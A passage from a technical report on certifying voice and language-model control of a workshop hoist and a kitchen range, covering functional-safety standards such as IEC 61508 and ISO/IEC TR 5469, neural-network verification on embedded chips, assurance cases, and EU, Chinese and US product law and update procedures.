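| Advisory | Recommends, while a person decides and acts | Suggests where to put a load |
| Human review | Produces a plan or code that a person checks first | Drafts a sequence of lifts |
| Autonomous, low risk | Issues commands where little can go wrong | Switches on a work light |
| Autonomous, high risk | Issues commands that affect safety, without approval | Lowers a load as soon as it interprets "down a bit" |

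None of the 66 studies in the review let a language model act alone in high-risk settings. Four let one act alone on low-risk tasks, such as choosing comfortable temperatures. Letting a language model control a hoist directly would therefore give it a riskier role than any of these studies did.

This shows restraint among researchers, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if a model did have that authority. Neubauer and colleagues also left out preprints and vendors' demonstrations, so some companies may have gone further without publishing a study. Even the cautious uses have had little testing in practice. Of the 15 studies on control, 12 used only simulations. The main field trial ran for about seven and a half weeks in an office, with people involved in the decisions. It reported energy savings of 47.9%. No study described sustained operation.

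Neubauer and colleagues argue that before a model can do more than give advice, it needs software that enforces limits, independent sensors that detect problems, and a hard-coded fallback controller. They found none of these in current prototypes. One system for controlling chillers took about 2 seconds per decision, which is fast enough for equipment whose state changes over minutes but far too slow for the hoist.

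Trials on industrial machines have mostly aimed to show that language control works at all. Fraunhofer IDMT's *Intuitive machine control using speech recognition* (2023) announced a system that some industrial customers were already testing. It lets a worker hold a workpiece with both hands while saying "lower the arm". A wrong movement during this step could crush a hand. The announcement describes the recognition as reliable in factory noise but gives no error rates.

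*Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues, 2025) connects a language model to machines through OPC UA, a common industrial communication standard. The model reads or changes a machine's settings using one of three predefined tools, so a designer can at least list what it might request. But Taukoor and colleagues note that no safety check sits between the model and the controller, though Hofmann and colleagues mention that one could be added. *LMPVC and Policy Bank* (2025) gives the model more freedom by having it write code for industrial robots and reuse routines that people have taught it by voice. Each new routine can add movements that nobody considered when rating the hazards, so limits outside the language layer matter even more.

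## Certifying learned components on embedded hardware

The hoist's zone sensor, enabling switch, speed limit and brake contain no learned software, which gets its behaviour from training data instead of written rules. An assessor, an expert independent of the designers, can therefore check them against existing standards. Assessment is much harder if the manufacturer wants to count the spoken stop as a safety function, because that function relies on a trained network to detect the word "stop".

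### Why IEC 61508-3 fits a trained network badly

IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general standard for safety functions, expects engineers to trace software to a written specification. For the range's heating control, one requirement might be that the relay opens within a second of the oven door opening. A reviewer can trace this requirement to a few lines of code and the test that checks them, and can trace any line of code back to its requirement.

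A stop-word detector might have 200,000 weights, the numbers by which a network multiplies its inputs, and no group of them corresponds to "respond to a hoarse voice". ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, explains that the choice of training data takes the place of the specification. If the training recordings include no hoarse voices, a reviewer won't find the omission by reading the code.

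Corrections to a learned detector are also hard to isolate. In ordinary safety software, engineers usually give each risk its own countermeasure and test it separately. But if they add 500 recordings of hoarse voices to the detector's training data, retraining may change all 200,000 weights, and the detector may get worse at recognizing "stop" next to a grinder.

Test coverage is also much less informative for neural networks. IEC 61508-3 recommends tests that run every statement and branch of a program. But a typical network does the same multiplications for every input and has hardly any branches, so a tester can reach almost 100% coverage with a single recording and learn very little from it.

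Much of IEC 61508-3 still applies when a system includes a neural network. An annex of TR 5469 goes through the standard's techniques one by one. Coding rules and code analysis suit the ordinary software that runs the network but are difficult to apply to the network itself. Performance tests, failure analysis and tests based only on inputs and outputs suit both.

Engineers can also specify a network by how it must behave. ISO/IEC point to standards for sensors that detect people, which break detection down into measurable requirements, such as a number of pixels that must return a value within a tolerance. These requirements apply whatever software does the detecting. A specification for the stop-word detector could state how loud the shout and the workshop noise may be, how fast the detector must react, and how often it may miss the word. A tester can check whether the detector meets this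 specification even if nobody can explain which weights make it work.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 classifies AI in two ways, starting with how the product uses it. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Level | Use of AI | Example on the hoist |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | A network decides when to close the brake |
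| A2 | Inside the safety system, without automatic decisions | A network listens to the brake and reports wear |
| B1 | Only during development, for a function that can then decide automatically | A language model writes the code of the height monitor |
| B2 | Only during development, without automatic decisions | A language model suggests extra test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | Recognition errors make the zone sensor act more often |
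| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | Voice control of a work light |

Level B is easy to overlook. A manufacturer is at level B if its engineers use an AI coding tool to write the firmware for the range's heating control, even if the finished range contains no AI.

The second classification depends on what engineers can demonstrate. In class I, existing safety standards are enough, as with a simple formula whose parameters an engineer can check by hand. In class II, the standards cover only part of what is needed, but engineers can find additional methods for the rest. In class III, no known methods cover the rest. One product can contain components from several classes. For example, the library that does the multiplications may be class I and the network that uses it class II or III.

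| Level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards apply | Existing standards plus "appropriate" further requirements | No adequate methods known in 2024 |
| D | Existing standards apply | Existing standards apply | Existing standards apply |

At levels A1 to C, the AI must also finish learning before the product is in use, but at level D it may continue learning after that.

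The class II entry is the weak point of this table. It is the same for a network that closes the brake and for one that only affects how often the brake has to act. TR 5469 leaves each project to decide which requirements are appropriate, so two competent assessors could easily ask for different things.

### Classifying four designs

Suppose the range's recogniser runs on its own processor and can set only the kitchen timer and the oven light. It can't send anything to the heating control, so it is at level D, which requires "sufficient segregation and behaviour control". The manufacturer could use any kind of AI for this recogniser, including a large language model.

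The example range's full voice control is a borderline case between levels C and D because it also requests heat. Separate hardware keeps it from corrupting the control that grants permission. But false activations still make the permission control refuse more often, and ISO/IEC gives a change in the demands on a safety system as an example of level C. The manufacturer could argue for level D because the permission control makes the same checks however many requests arrive. The argument would be stronger if that control ignored all voice requests except "off" for an hour after ten refusals. Making the case for level D is worthwhile for a range that uses a large language model, since a class III model has no recognised route to certification at level C.

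The hoist's recogniser is clearly at level C, because with the threshold that rejects 8% of commands, its errors place a demand on the safety functions about three times a year. If it has a small fixed vocabulary, it can plausibly be class II, because engineers can list the commands, record them in realistic noise and count the errors. The additional requirements could include a counter to check whether demands exceed the number the manufacturer assumed. The recogniser also wouldn't be allowed to adapt to its operator's voice during work, because that would be learning in use.

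The third design is a learned stop-word detector that is itself a safety function. On the example hoist, the spoken stop is an extra not counted in the risk assessment, and ISO/IEC put such extras at level C as long as their failure isn't critical to the accepted level of risk. If the manufacturer leaves out another safeguard because it relies on the detector, the same detector on the same chip moves to level A1.

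One of ISO/IEC's worked examples supports this rating. In it, a network on a mobile warehouse robot turns camera images into distances, and ordinary code then checks whether the robot must stop. ISO/IEC rate the network A1 even though it only supplies the distances, so a detector that makes the decision itself is unlikely to rate lower. The detector may still be class II, because it has a fixed size and listens for a single word.

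A large language model in the same role would also be A1, but it probably belongs in class III. The manufacturer usually can't inspect the training data to see which dangerous situations they cover, and small changes to the model's instructions can change its answers. ISO/IEC don't classify language models by name, so a manufacturer could try to argue for class II, but it would need methods for showing that the model has the required properties. Higher accuracy isn't enough, although models have improved greatly since 2024.

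### The successor in draft

TR 5469 contains no requirements, so a product can't comply with it. Its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, gives the scope of Part 1 as AI inside a safety function, ordinary safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI used to develop safety functions. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series will also cover how security threats can affect an AI system's safety.

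Comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS) catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. In May, DIN still listed Parts 1 and 2 as projects. None of these records shows a published part, so the detailed requirements may still change.

The delay matters because IEC 61508 is about to depend on the new series. The draft third edition of IEC 61508-1, which BSI put out for comment, applies to class I software, but to class II software only in combination with the additional requirements of TS 22440. iTeh Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) gave 14 September 2026 as the planned publication date for the software part. If the new edition of IEC 61508 comes out before TS 22440, a manufacturer with a class II detector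 will have a standard that refers to unpublished requirements. Until TS 22440 is published, the practical course is to use TR 5469 as a checklist and agree on the rest with the assessor in writing before development starts.

### Reduced-precision weights

Developers usually train a network with 32-bit numbers and then round its weights to 8 bits so that it fits on a small chip. In a common method, the stored whole number is

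*q = round(w / s)*

where w is the original weight and s is the size of one step. If the largest weight is 1.27 and the available numbers go up to 127, a step is 0.01. A weight of 0.237 is then stored as 24, which stands for 0.24.

Each rounding error is tiny and many cancel out, but they can still flip a decision near the threshold. If a hoist stops at scores above 0.50, a quiet "stop" that scored 0.51 before rounding might score 0.49 afterwards, and the load would keep moving. ISO/IEC describe compressing a model this way as useful but call for careful analysis of the risk of performance loss.

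Average accuracy can stay almost the same even when rounding changes many individual results. Suppose that after rounding, 80 of 10,000 test recordings go from right to wrong and 70 go from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points, but the 80 new errors could include 30 missed stop commands.

The assessor should therefore ask for a list of every recording on which the two versions differ, with the missed stops shown separately. The main test results must come from the rounded network on the chip that the manufacturer will ship. Trials of the original network don't count towards n in the 3/n rule.

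### Compilers and libraries

One compiler rearranges a trained network's calculations, another translates them into machine code for the chip, and libraries carry out the multiplications. A mistake in any of these programs could change the detector's decisions on the chip, even if it passed every test on the developer's desktop computer.

Even without a bug, the programs can change a result, because computers round after each step. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because the 1 is lost in rounding. If a compiler reorders the steps to subtract first, the result is 1. The numbers inside a network are usually closer in size, so the differences are much smaller, but they can still change a decision near the threshold.

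IEC 61508-3 recommends using certified tools, but ISO/IEC say this is difficult for AI because developers rely on off-the-shelf software. ISO/IEC distinguish between training a network and using it. Developers may train a network with TensorFlow, a general machine-learning framework, and then convert it with TensorRT, an Nvidia tool that ISO/IEC describe as certified.

The assessor can ask for the exact version, settings and any certificate of each tool whose output ends up in the product. The manufacturer should also run the same recordings through the original and compiled networks and explain any difference in output that exceeds an agreed tolerance.

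The assessor should tie the approval to a digital fingerprint of the final file, because retraining the network on the same recordings may produce a different detector. In *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, Ladkin refers to Cambridge researchers who obtained networks that behaved differently just by changing the order of the training data.

### Worst-case running time

The stop detector in *VoiceGuard* had a median delay of 210 milliseconds, but for a safety function the slowest run matters more. If, once in 10,000 runs, another program on the chip occupies the memory and the hoist's detector takes 1.5 seconds, the load comes down 20 centimetres.

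The running time of a simple network is easier to bound than that of much ordinary software, because the network does the same amount of work each time. If the detector needs 5 million multiplications and the chip is guaranteed to do at least 100 million a second, one pass takes at most 50 milliseconds. ISO/IEC therefore consider worst-case timing analysis applicable to AI. A large language model's running time is harder to bound because its answers vary in length, though software can cut them off at a fixed number of tokens.

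The assessor should ask for a calculated upper limit on the detector's running time and for the longest time measured on the real chip while every other program runs at full load. If the hoist relies on the detector, it also needs a watchdog, a separate timer that applies the brake if the detector hasn't reported on time.

### Memory faults

Heat, wear or radiation can flip a bit in the chip's memory, and the effect depends on which bit flips. If the lowest bit of the stored weight 24 flips, the weight becomes 25, which hardly matters. If the highest bit flips, it becomes −104, so the network multiplies by −1.04 instead of 0.24. In the 32-bit format, a single flip can turn 0.5 into a number with 39 digits. The 8-bit format therefore limits the damage, which partly makes up for its rounding errors.

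ISO/IEC cite research that found deep networks to be fairly insensitive to flipped bits in their weights. That describes the average error, but the assessor also needs to know about the exceptions. The manufacturer can find them by fault injection, flipping bits on purpose and checking whether the detector still recognizes "stop". A detector with 200,000 weights of 8 bits each has 1.6 million bits to test. If only a few hundred turn out to be critical, the manufacturer can store those twice.

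Running the network three times and taking a majority vote catches a brief glitch in the processor but not a damaged weight, because all three runs use the same one. A checksum, a number computed from all the weights and compared with a stored value, catches the damaged weight but not a faulty multiplier. The detector can also process a stored recording of "stop" every few minutes to confirm that the whole calculation still works.

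The assessor can ask for the fault-injection results and for proof that each self-test detects its intended fault. These tests resemble those a class B appliance control already needs. The chip can also have its own rating, since BSI's draft allows safety integrity levels for hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. A high rating means that the chip calculates reliably, but the network it runs can still be wrong.

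### Dependence on a remote server

A model that is too large for the chip may run on the supplier's server. If the server is available 99.9% of the time and the hoist needs a spoken stop ten times in a 2,000-hour year, server outages alone would cause the hoist to miss one stop in 1,000, or 5 in a million hours. Performance level c allows no more than 3 failures in a million hours, and recognition errors would add to the total.

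The supplier may also change the model without telling the manufacturer, and the assessor can't test the new version in advance. Any learned function that counts towards safety should therefore run on the machine itself.

The range can still use a server to interpret requests for heat, as long as it handles "off" locally. A delayed command is a greater danger than a lost one, because the oven could start after the cook has given up and left. The assessor should ask for these tests:

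- The tester cuts the connection at each stage of a command, and nothing heats up unasked.
- The tester delays a valid command by a minute, and the range discards it because its time stamp is too old.
- The tester replaces the server with a program that sends every valid command in random order, and the permission control still blocks all heating that nobody has enabled.

### An assurance case for the range

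An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the range, the main claim could be that in a household kitchen, a voice command can't start heating unless someone has prepared the oven at the panel, and can't prevent anyone from switching the heating off by hand. Three further claims support it:

1. The permission control blocks any request that nobody has enabled. The evidence includes its class B assessment and the test that sends valid heating commands straight to the controller.
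2. The language layer can't interfere with that control. The evidence includes the circuit diagram and tests in which the language layer crashes, overloads its processor or runs hostile software.
3. Wrong commands that get through after someone has enabled the oven do little harm. The evidence includes the limits of 250 °C and three hours, the repetition of each command to the user, and measured error rates.

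Only the third claim depends on learned software. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, structures such a claim in six stages. Self-driving car researchers also refer to it, for example in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025). The requirement in the second row of the table is assumed for illustration.

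| AMLAS stage | Result for the range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The recogniser matters for wrong temperatures and durations after someone has enabled the oven | Hazard table |
| Safety requirements | Fewer than 1% of heating commands get a wrong number, from 3 m away with the extractor fan on | Reasoning from the hazard table to the 1% |
| Data | Recordings represent the kitchens and people in the stated use | Data specification; checks of the labels |
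| Model learning | The developer had good reasons for choosing this model | Record of the versions tried and their results |
| Verification | The finished model meets the requirement on new recordings | 300 commands without an error for each group of speakers, tested by people who didn't train the model |
| Deployment | The model still meets the requirement inside the range | Tests on the final chip; record of how often users correct a temperature |

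ISO/IEC give four checks for the data. Every dangerous situation in the hazard analysis needs matching recordings, the recordings should cover the reasonable variations, there must be enough of them, and the result shouldn't change under differences a person would consider irrelevant. A manufacturer can easily fail the second check by having recordings of children and recordings with the extractor fan on, but none of a child speaking over the fan. Labels need checking as well. In ISO/IEC's example of a car camera, two people label each image independently and a third relabels a random 10%.

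A manufacturer that buys its recogniser from a supplier may have little evidence for the data and model-learning stages. This gap is acceptable for the range because the first stage left the recogniser with only minor hazards, and the manufacturer can test the finished product. It would not be acceptable for a stop-word detector at level A1, because missing training data might cause the detector to miss a shout.

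People writing an assurance case tend to look for evidence that supports it. To counter this, Assurance 2.0, the method used for the self-driving framework, also has them record defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false. One defeater for the range is that a person might press the enable button without noticing the plastic tray in the oven. The tray would burn even if all the evidence in the table were perfect, so either the case has to argue separately that this risk is acceptable, or the design has to change.

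### What existing certificates cover

A certificate with "AI" in its title may not cover whether a trained network makes the right safety decision. For example, ISO/IEC mention TensorRT's certification in connection with converting a model for use on a device. The certification is valuable evidence about the tool, but it can't show that a particular stop-word detector recognizes "stop", because the weights come from the detector's developer.

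Germany's TÜV testing organisations presented their first joint certification programme for AI in November 2026, according to TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. The programme starts in 2027. Hesse (2026) reports in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* that its pilots involved the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg and a care-work application called CoPilot Pflege. None of these pilots is an obvious precedent for certifying a network that closes a hoist's brake.

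Worked examples come closer to covering safety functions, but they aren't certificates. ISO/IEC's example of how to apply TR 5469 is a warehouse robot with a learned protective stop. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, to a neural network that estimates a car battery's charge. Both examples show which documents an assessor could expect, but they don't establish that an assessor has accepted them.

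A buyer of a certified stop-word detector should check that the certificate or its supporting report includes the exact safety function, its performance level or SIL, the fingerprint of the network, the chip, and the noise and speakers for which the result holds. If the safety function isn't named, the certificate probably covers the development process, the tools or the hardware.

### Keeping learned software out of safety functions, or certifying it

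Many safety engineers would keep learned software out of safety functions. Ladkin's *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) calls it an open question how to verify and validate such software for safety-critical use. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, although ISO/IEC report that this entry is under review. A planned amendment to the railway software standard would acknowledge the potential of AI only in areas that aren't safety-critical, according to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*.

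The car industry has gone further with ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI inside safety-related vehicle systems, including errors that occur when nothing has broken (iTeh Standards, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*). Car makers have good reason to use AI in these systems, since no simple sensor can tell a pedestrian from a lamp post. Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, writes in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* that the burden of proof may shift. Kindermann writes that after an accident today, people would ask why a manufacturer had taken the risk of using AI, but one day they might ask why it hadn't used AI that would have prevented the accident. Some people think that day will never come, Kindermann notes, and others think it has already passed.

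The stop-word detector shows how far testing could support the second view. With ten stops in a 2,000-hour year, level c allows it to miss about one stop in 1,700. By the 3/n rule, 5,000 independent recordings without a miss would support that rate, and a manufacturer could realistically collect that many. If the detector missed one, about 7,900 recordings would be needed. This is far less testing than the millions of operating hours needed to test for unwanted movements, because every recording contains a stop command.

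However, the result holds only for noise like that in the recordings. The detector could measure the noise and safely stop the hoist whenever the workshop gets louder than it was in the tests. But the hoist would then stop every time someone used the grinder, and the workers would soon want the feature removed. Recordings made next to the grinder would help only if the detector can detect "stop" over it, and the recognisers tested in workshop noise mostly couldn't recognise single words when the noise was loudest.

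This risk is unnecessary for the hoist, because its zone sensor and enabling switch already protect people without learned software, as do the range's door switch and panel button. Certifying a learned safety function makes more sense where no simpler sensor can detect the hazard, for example if a camera has to distinguish a hand guiding the load from a hand trapped under it. Even then, the manufacturer should first check whether a lower speed or a different way of guiding the load would make that distinction unnecessary.

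## Meeting the law and controlling changes after sale

In the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, covers the hoist. It excludes household appliances that fall under the Low Voltage Directive or the Radio Equipment Directive. A range with Wi-Fi falls under the Radio Equipment Directive, and one without any radio falls under the Low Voltage Directive.

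| Law | Range | Hoist | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Excluded | Covered | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk rules for AI in products | Probably not high-risk | Only through additions to the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Covered if it connects to a network or another device | Same | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for the rest |
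| Product Liability Directive | Covered | Covered | Products first sold after 9 December 2026 |

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, though some older guides give 14 January. Lawmakers had miscalculated the dates and corrected them five days after publication, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. A further amendment on digitalisation and common specifications was under negotiation in 2026 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). It isn't among the amendments that IBF Solutions lists up to 27 July.

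### What the hoist has to do

The Machinery Regulation requires hold-to-run controls on powered lifting machines, which is a problem for the example hoist. The only exception is for movements with no risk of the load or the machine colliding, and these must stop automatically at preselected positions.

The example hoist lets speech alone move the load while its guarded zone is empty of people. This condition isn't enough, because the load could still hit a bench and "down a bit" doesn't name a preselected position. The manufacturer should therefore require the operator to hold the enabling switch during every movement, except between preset heights along a clear path. But the switch only permits a movement that the voice command starts, so the manufacturer should check with an assessor that the combination counts as hold-to-run.

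Several other requirements in the Machinery Regulation affect voice control:

| Requirement | Consequence for the hoist |
|---|---|
| The machine starts only when someone deliberately operates a control | A false activation must not move the load |
| If one control has several functions, the machine displays the chosen action and asks for confirmation where necessary | The operator needs to see "down, 0.5 m", because one microphone controls everything |
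| Controls are outside the danger zone unless they have to be inside it | The headset shouldn't work everywhere the operator can walk |
| Controls withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to cause danger | The risk assessment has to include hostile sound |
| A lost wireless connection causes no hazard | The load stops and the brake holds it |

The regulation doesn't prohibit voice control, but it makes a hoist that moves on words alone very hard to justify.

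### When a learned component needs outside assessment

A manufacturer can assess most machines itself. The exceptions include safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* confirms that an outside body must assess these. If the system is built into a hoist, the outside body assesses only that system.

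The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A stop-word detector with fixed weights arguably doesn't evolve once it leaves the factory, but its behaviour developed through machine learning, and an authority could decide that this makes it self-evolving. A manufacturer that wants to count such a detector as a safety function should plan for outside assessment, since finding out late that it is required would cost far more.

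The example hoist mostly avoids this question because its spoken stop doesn't count as a safety function. The manufacturer's advertising has to be consistent with that, because a component's intended purpose under the AI Act depends partly on promotional material, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A brochure promising that the hoist "protects you when you shout" would undermine the claim that the detector is only a convenience.

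### Whether the AI Act treats voice control as high-risk

AI in a product is high-risk under the AI Act if the product is covered by one of the laws the Act lists and requires third-party conformity assessment, and the AI is either a safety component of the product or the product itself.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Voice control is meant to assist the user, so it normally has no safety function. But a component also counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property, whatever its purpose. A language layer that could switch on an oven by itself might well meet this second test. The example range is much less likely to meet it, because a separate control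 blocks heating that nobody has enabled.

The European Commission expects most smart home appliances to fall outside the definition, but lists door locks, thermostats and child locks as possible exceptions. Its draft was written in May, before the amendment, and isn't binding.

An electric range might not count as high-risk even if its language layer is dangerous. The Radio Equipment Directive lets manufacturers assess electrical safety themselves, so the second condition probably isn't met. There is some doubt because the directive allows self-assessment of certain other aspects of radio equipment only if the manufacturer applies harmonised standards, and the draft treats that restriction as equivalent to third-party assessment. A gas range already needs third-party assessment, so the same voice control could be high-risk there if its failure might cause a fire. Because the category depends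 heavily on which assessment the law already requires for the product, a manufacturer shouldn't use it in place of a hazard table.

The high-risk rules now apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products and from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as AI used in recruitment. Machinery is treated separately, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the deadline for adopting these requirements, but the amendment says they must apply by then. Manufacturers should therefore receive the final text before that date, though perhaps not long before.

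### Cybersecurity and liability

The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, lists "smart home general purpose virtual assistants" as class I important products. Manufacturers can assess these assistants themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards or an equivalent. Otherwise, an outside body must do the assessment. A smart speaker that controls the whole house fits this category. The example range probably doesn't, because its core function is cooking, and containing an important product doesn't by itself make the range an important product. The range would then fall in the default class, which allows self-assessment.

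Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers who learn that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability have had to report it within 24 hours and give more detail within 72 hours. The rule also covers products sold before that date. If thieves were using a recording to open voice-controlled locks, the manufacturer would almost certainly have to report it. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also fix vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. A kitchen range that people keep for 15 years needs support for longer than the five-year minimum.

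The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, whether or not they were careless, and explicitly counts software as a product. It covers injury and damage to private property, but not damage to the defective product itself or to property used only for work. If a defective range burns down a kitchen, the owner can claim under the directive for the kitchen but not for the range. An injured hoist operator can claim, but the workshop can't use the directive to recover the cost of a crushed machine.

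Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they sold the product. The directive removes this defence for defects caused by software updates under their control, or by the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer can therefore be liable for a range that was safe when sold in 2027 if such an update installs a defective language model in 2029. A court can also presume a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to.

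### China's proposals for cars

Some of China's proposed rules on vehicle controls predate the Lynk & Co crash that drew attention to them. New Mobility News' *China redifines rules*, published ten days before the crash, described draft standards that would require physical controls for functions such as turn signals and hazard lights from 1 January 2027.

The rule most relevant to voice control is less certain. In March 2026, City News Service reported that new standards would cover spoken commands for headlights, braking and steering. While the car is moving, a command to deactivate one of these would either have no automatic effect or require a second confirmation plus a physical action, such as pressing a button. City News Service expected the rule to take effect in 2027 but didn't name the standard that contains it.

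*China* (2026), by the vehicle-regulation research institute IGARR, lists the main changes to GB 4094, the standard for vehicle controls and their symbols. The list includes new requirements for physical controls but not the double check. City News Service had called the rules on physical controls final and due to start on 1 July, but a week later IGARR described the standard as a draft. A further draft in October also suggests that the rules were still changing. Carmakers should treat the double check as a reported proposal, not a legal duty.

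The design would still be sensible because, as reported, it requires confirmation only for switching safety functions off. A driver on a dark road could turn the headlights back on without confirming anything.

### Product-safety law in the United States

No federal agency approves a kitchen range before it goes on sale in the United States, and federal law doesn't require ranges to meet UL 858. The Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers to report certain dangers, including defects that could create a substantial hazard. They generally have 24 hours to report after obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that such a danger exists. A manufacturer that fixes such a defect with a software update must still report it.

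Injured people can also sue under state law, usually by arguing that the design, manufacture or warnings were defective. The hoist isn't a consumer product, and workplace safety law puts most of the duties for it on the employer, though an injured worker may still be able to sue the manufacturer.

### When an update changes the product

Adding one sentence to a language model's instructions can change how a range behaves, even when nothing in the oven has changed. For example, if the manufacturer adds "avoid unnecessary questions", the model might respond to "heat the oven" by choosing 220 °C instead of asking for a temperature.

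The law may not treat a hoist as a new product after a digital change. Under the Machinery Regulation, the change is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer hadn't planned it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs certain additional protection. Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties.

| Change to the hoist | Substantial modification? |
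|---|---|
| The manufacturer installs a new recogniser that the original risk assessment allowed for | No |
| The workshop installs another recogniser, and the existing protection is still sufficient | Probably not |
| The workshop adds spoken control of sideways movement, which needs another person sensor connected to the safety controls | Probably |

Under the AI Act, a manufacturer can keep selling a high-risk product model without meeting the high-risk rules if at least one identical unit was lawfully on the market before those rules apply. A significant design change ends this exemption. Replacing the language model could well count as such a change, which gives manufacturers an awkward incentive to keep an old language model.

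Both thresholds are too high to use for deciding when to retest. The manufacturer should test every change that could alter which command reaches the controller, even if the law does not cover the change.

### A procedure for updates

The software version should be fixed and include everything that affects the command: the wake-word detector, recogniser, language model, instructions, list of functions, confidence thresholds and code that checks the output. If the model runs on a supplier's server, the contract should guarantee a named version and advance notice before the supplier withdraws it. The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to make this information easily accessible at all times.

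The manufacturer should rerun the tests on both the old and new versions, using the same hazardous commands and the same attacks, including planted instructions. Any new hazardous action should block the release, even if the total number of errors falls. The manufacturer should also keep some recordings hidden from the developers and replace them regularly. If developers adjust 20 successive versions until each passes the same 300 recordings, the last pass is weak evidence that the system will respond correctly to other speakers.

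Manufacturers should release updates in stages. Suppose 100,000 ranges are in use, and the manufacturer updates 1,000 of them a week before the rest. At six commands a day each, those 1,000 ranges receive 42,000 commands that week. If the update causes a wrong temperature once in 10,000 commands, about four such errors should occur, and the chance of at least one is about 98%. But if users report only one error in ten, the chance that the manufacturer hears of any is about 34%. The ranges should therefore count corrections automatically, such as a temperature change made seconds after a spoken command.

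The first 1,000 households in a staged release should include children, different accents and noisy kitchens, because volunteers alone may be more patient and speak more clearly to machines than other users. The release can reveal rare recognition errors, but it also exposes people to them, so the separate heating control must be reliable before the release starts.

Workshops need more warning of updates than households. If an update makes a hoist move 10 centimetres instead of 5 on the command "down a bit", an operator who has learned the old distance may leave a hand in the way. The update should wait until the hoist has no load and the operators know what has changed.

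The range should store the previous software version and be able to return to it without a network connection. It should switch back only while nothing is heating, and doing so must not restore an old security hole or undo an update to the heating control. If neither version is safe, the manufacturer should be able to disable spoken heating commands while leaving spoken "off" and the knobs working.

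A log of each command should link the request, its interpretation, the decision to allow or refuse it, and the physical action, and should include the time and software version.

### What logs can settle

After an accident, such a log can narrow down the cause considerably.

| Log from the range | Probable cause |
|---|---|
| The recording contains "one hundred" and the transcript "two hundred" | Misrecognition |
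| The transcript is "heat the oven" and the command is 220 °C, with no question in between | The software filled in the temperature |
| The recording contains only a television, and the control allowed the command | False activation while remote operation was enabled |
| The control refused the command, but current reached the element | A fault in the relay or the control |
| There was no spoken command, but someone pressed start on the panel | Ordinary use of the oven |

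Detecting a misrecognition requires the recording as well as the transcript, because the transcript contains only the recogniser's output. Logs cannot show what the speaker meant or whether there was a plastic tray in the oven.

The heating control should keep its own record of its decisions and the measured current, because a hijacked language layer could write a false record. The manufacturer should protect both this record and the language layer's against later changes, especially since the manufacturer may be the defendant in a lawsuit.

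The Machinery Regulation already requires some logging. A machine must be able to keep a record of interventions and of safety software versions for five years after each upload. Self-evolving machines designed to operate with some autonomy must also record data on their software's safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. Both records serve "exclusively" to demonstrate compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request. An employer therefore shouldn't use them to check how fast people work. The wording also leaves it unclear whether an injured worker could obtain them for a damages claim.

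### Privacy limits

None of these logs required by law has to contain a continuous recording of the kitchen. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a recording of an identifiable person is personal data. The manufacturer needs a legal basis for using it, may collect only what the purpose requires, and must delete it when that purpose ends. Stricter rules apply to voice samples used to recognise a particular person, because they are biometric data. The owner's agreement doesn't cover guests, and employees may not feel free to refuse their employer.

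Amendments to the AI Act haven't relaxed these general limits. Proposed changes to the data-protection rules were still under negotiation in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

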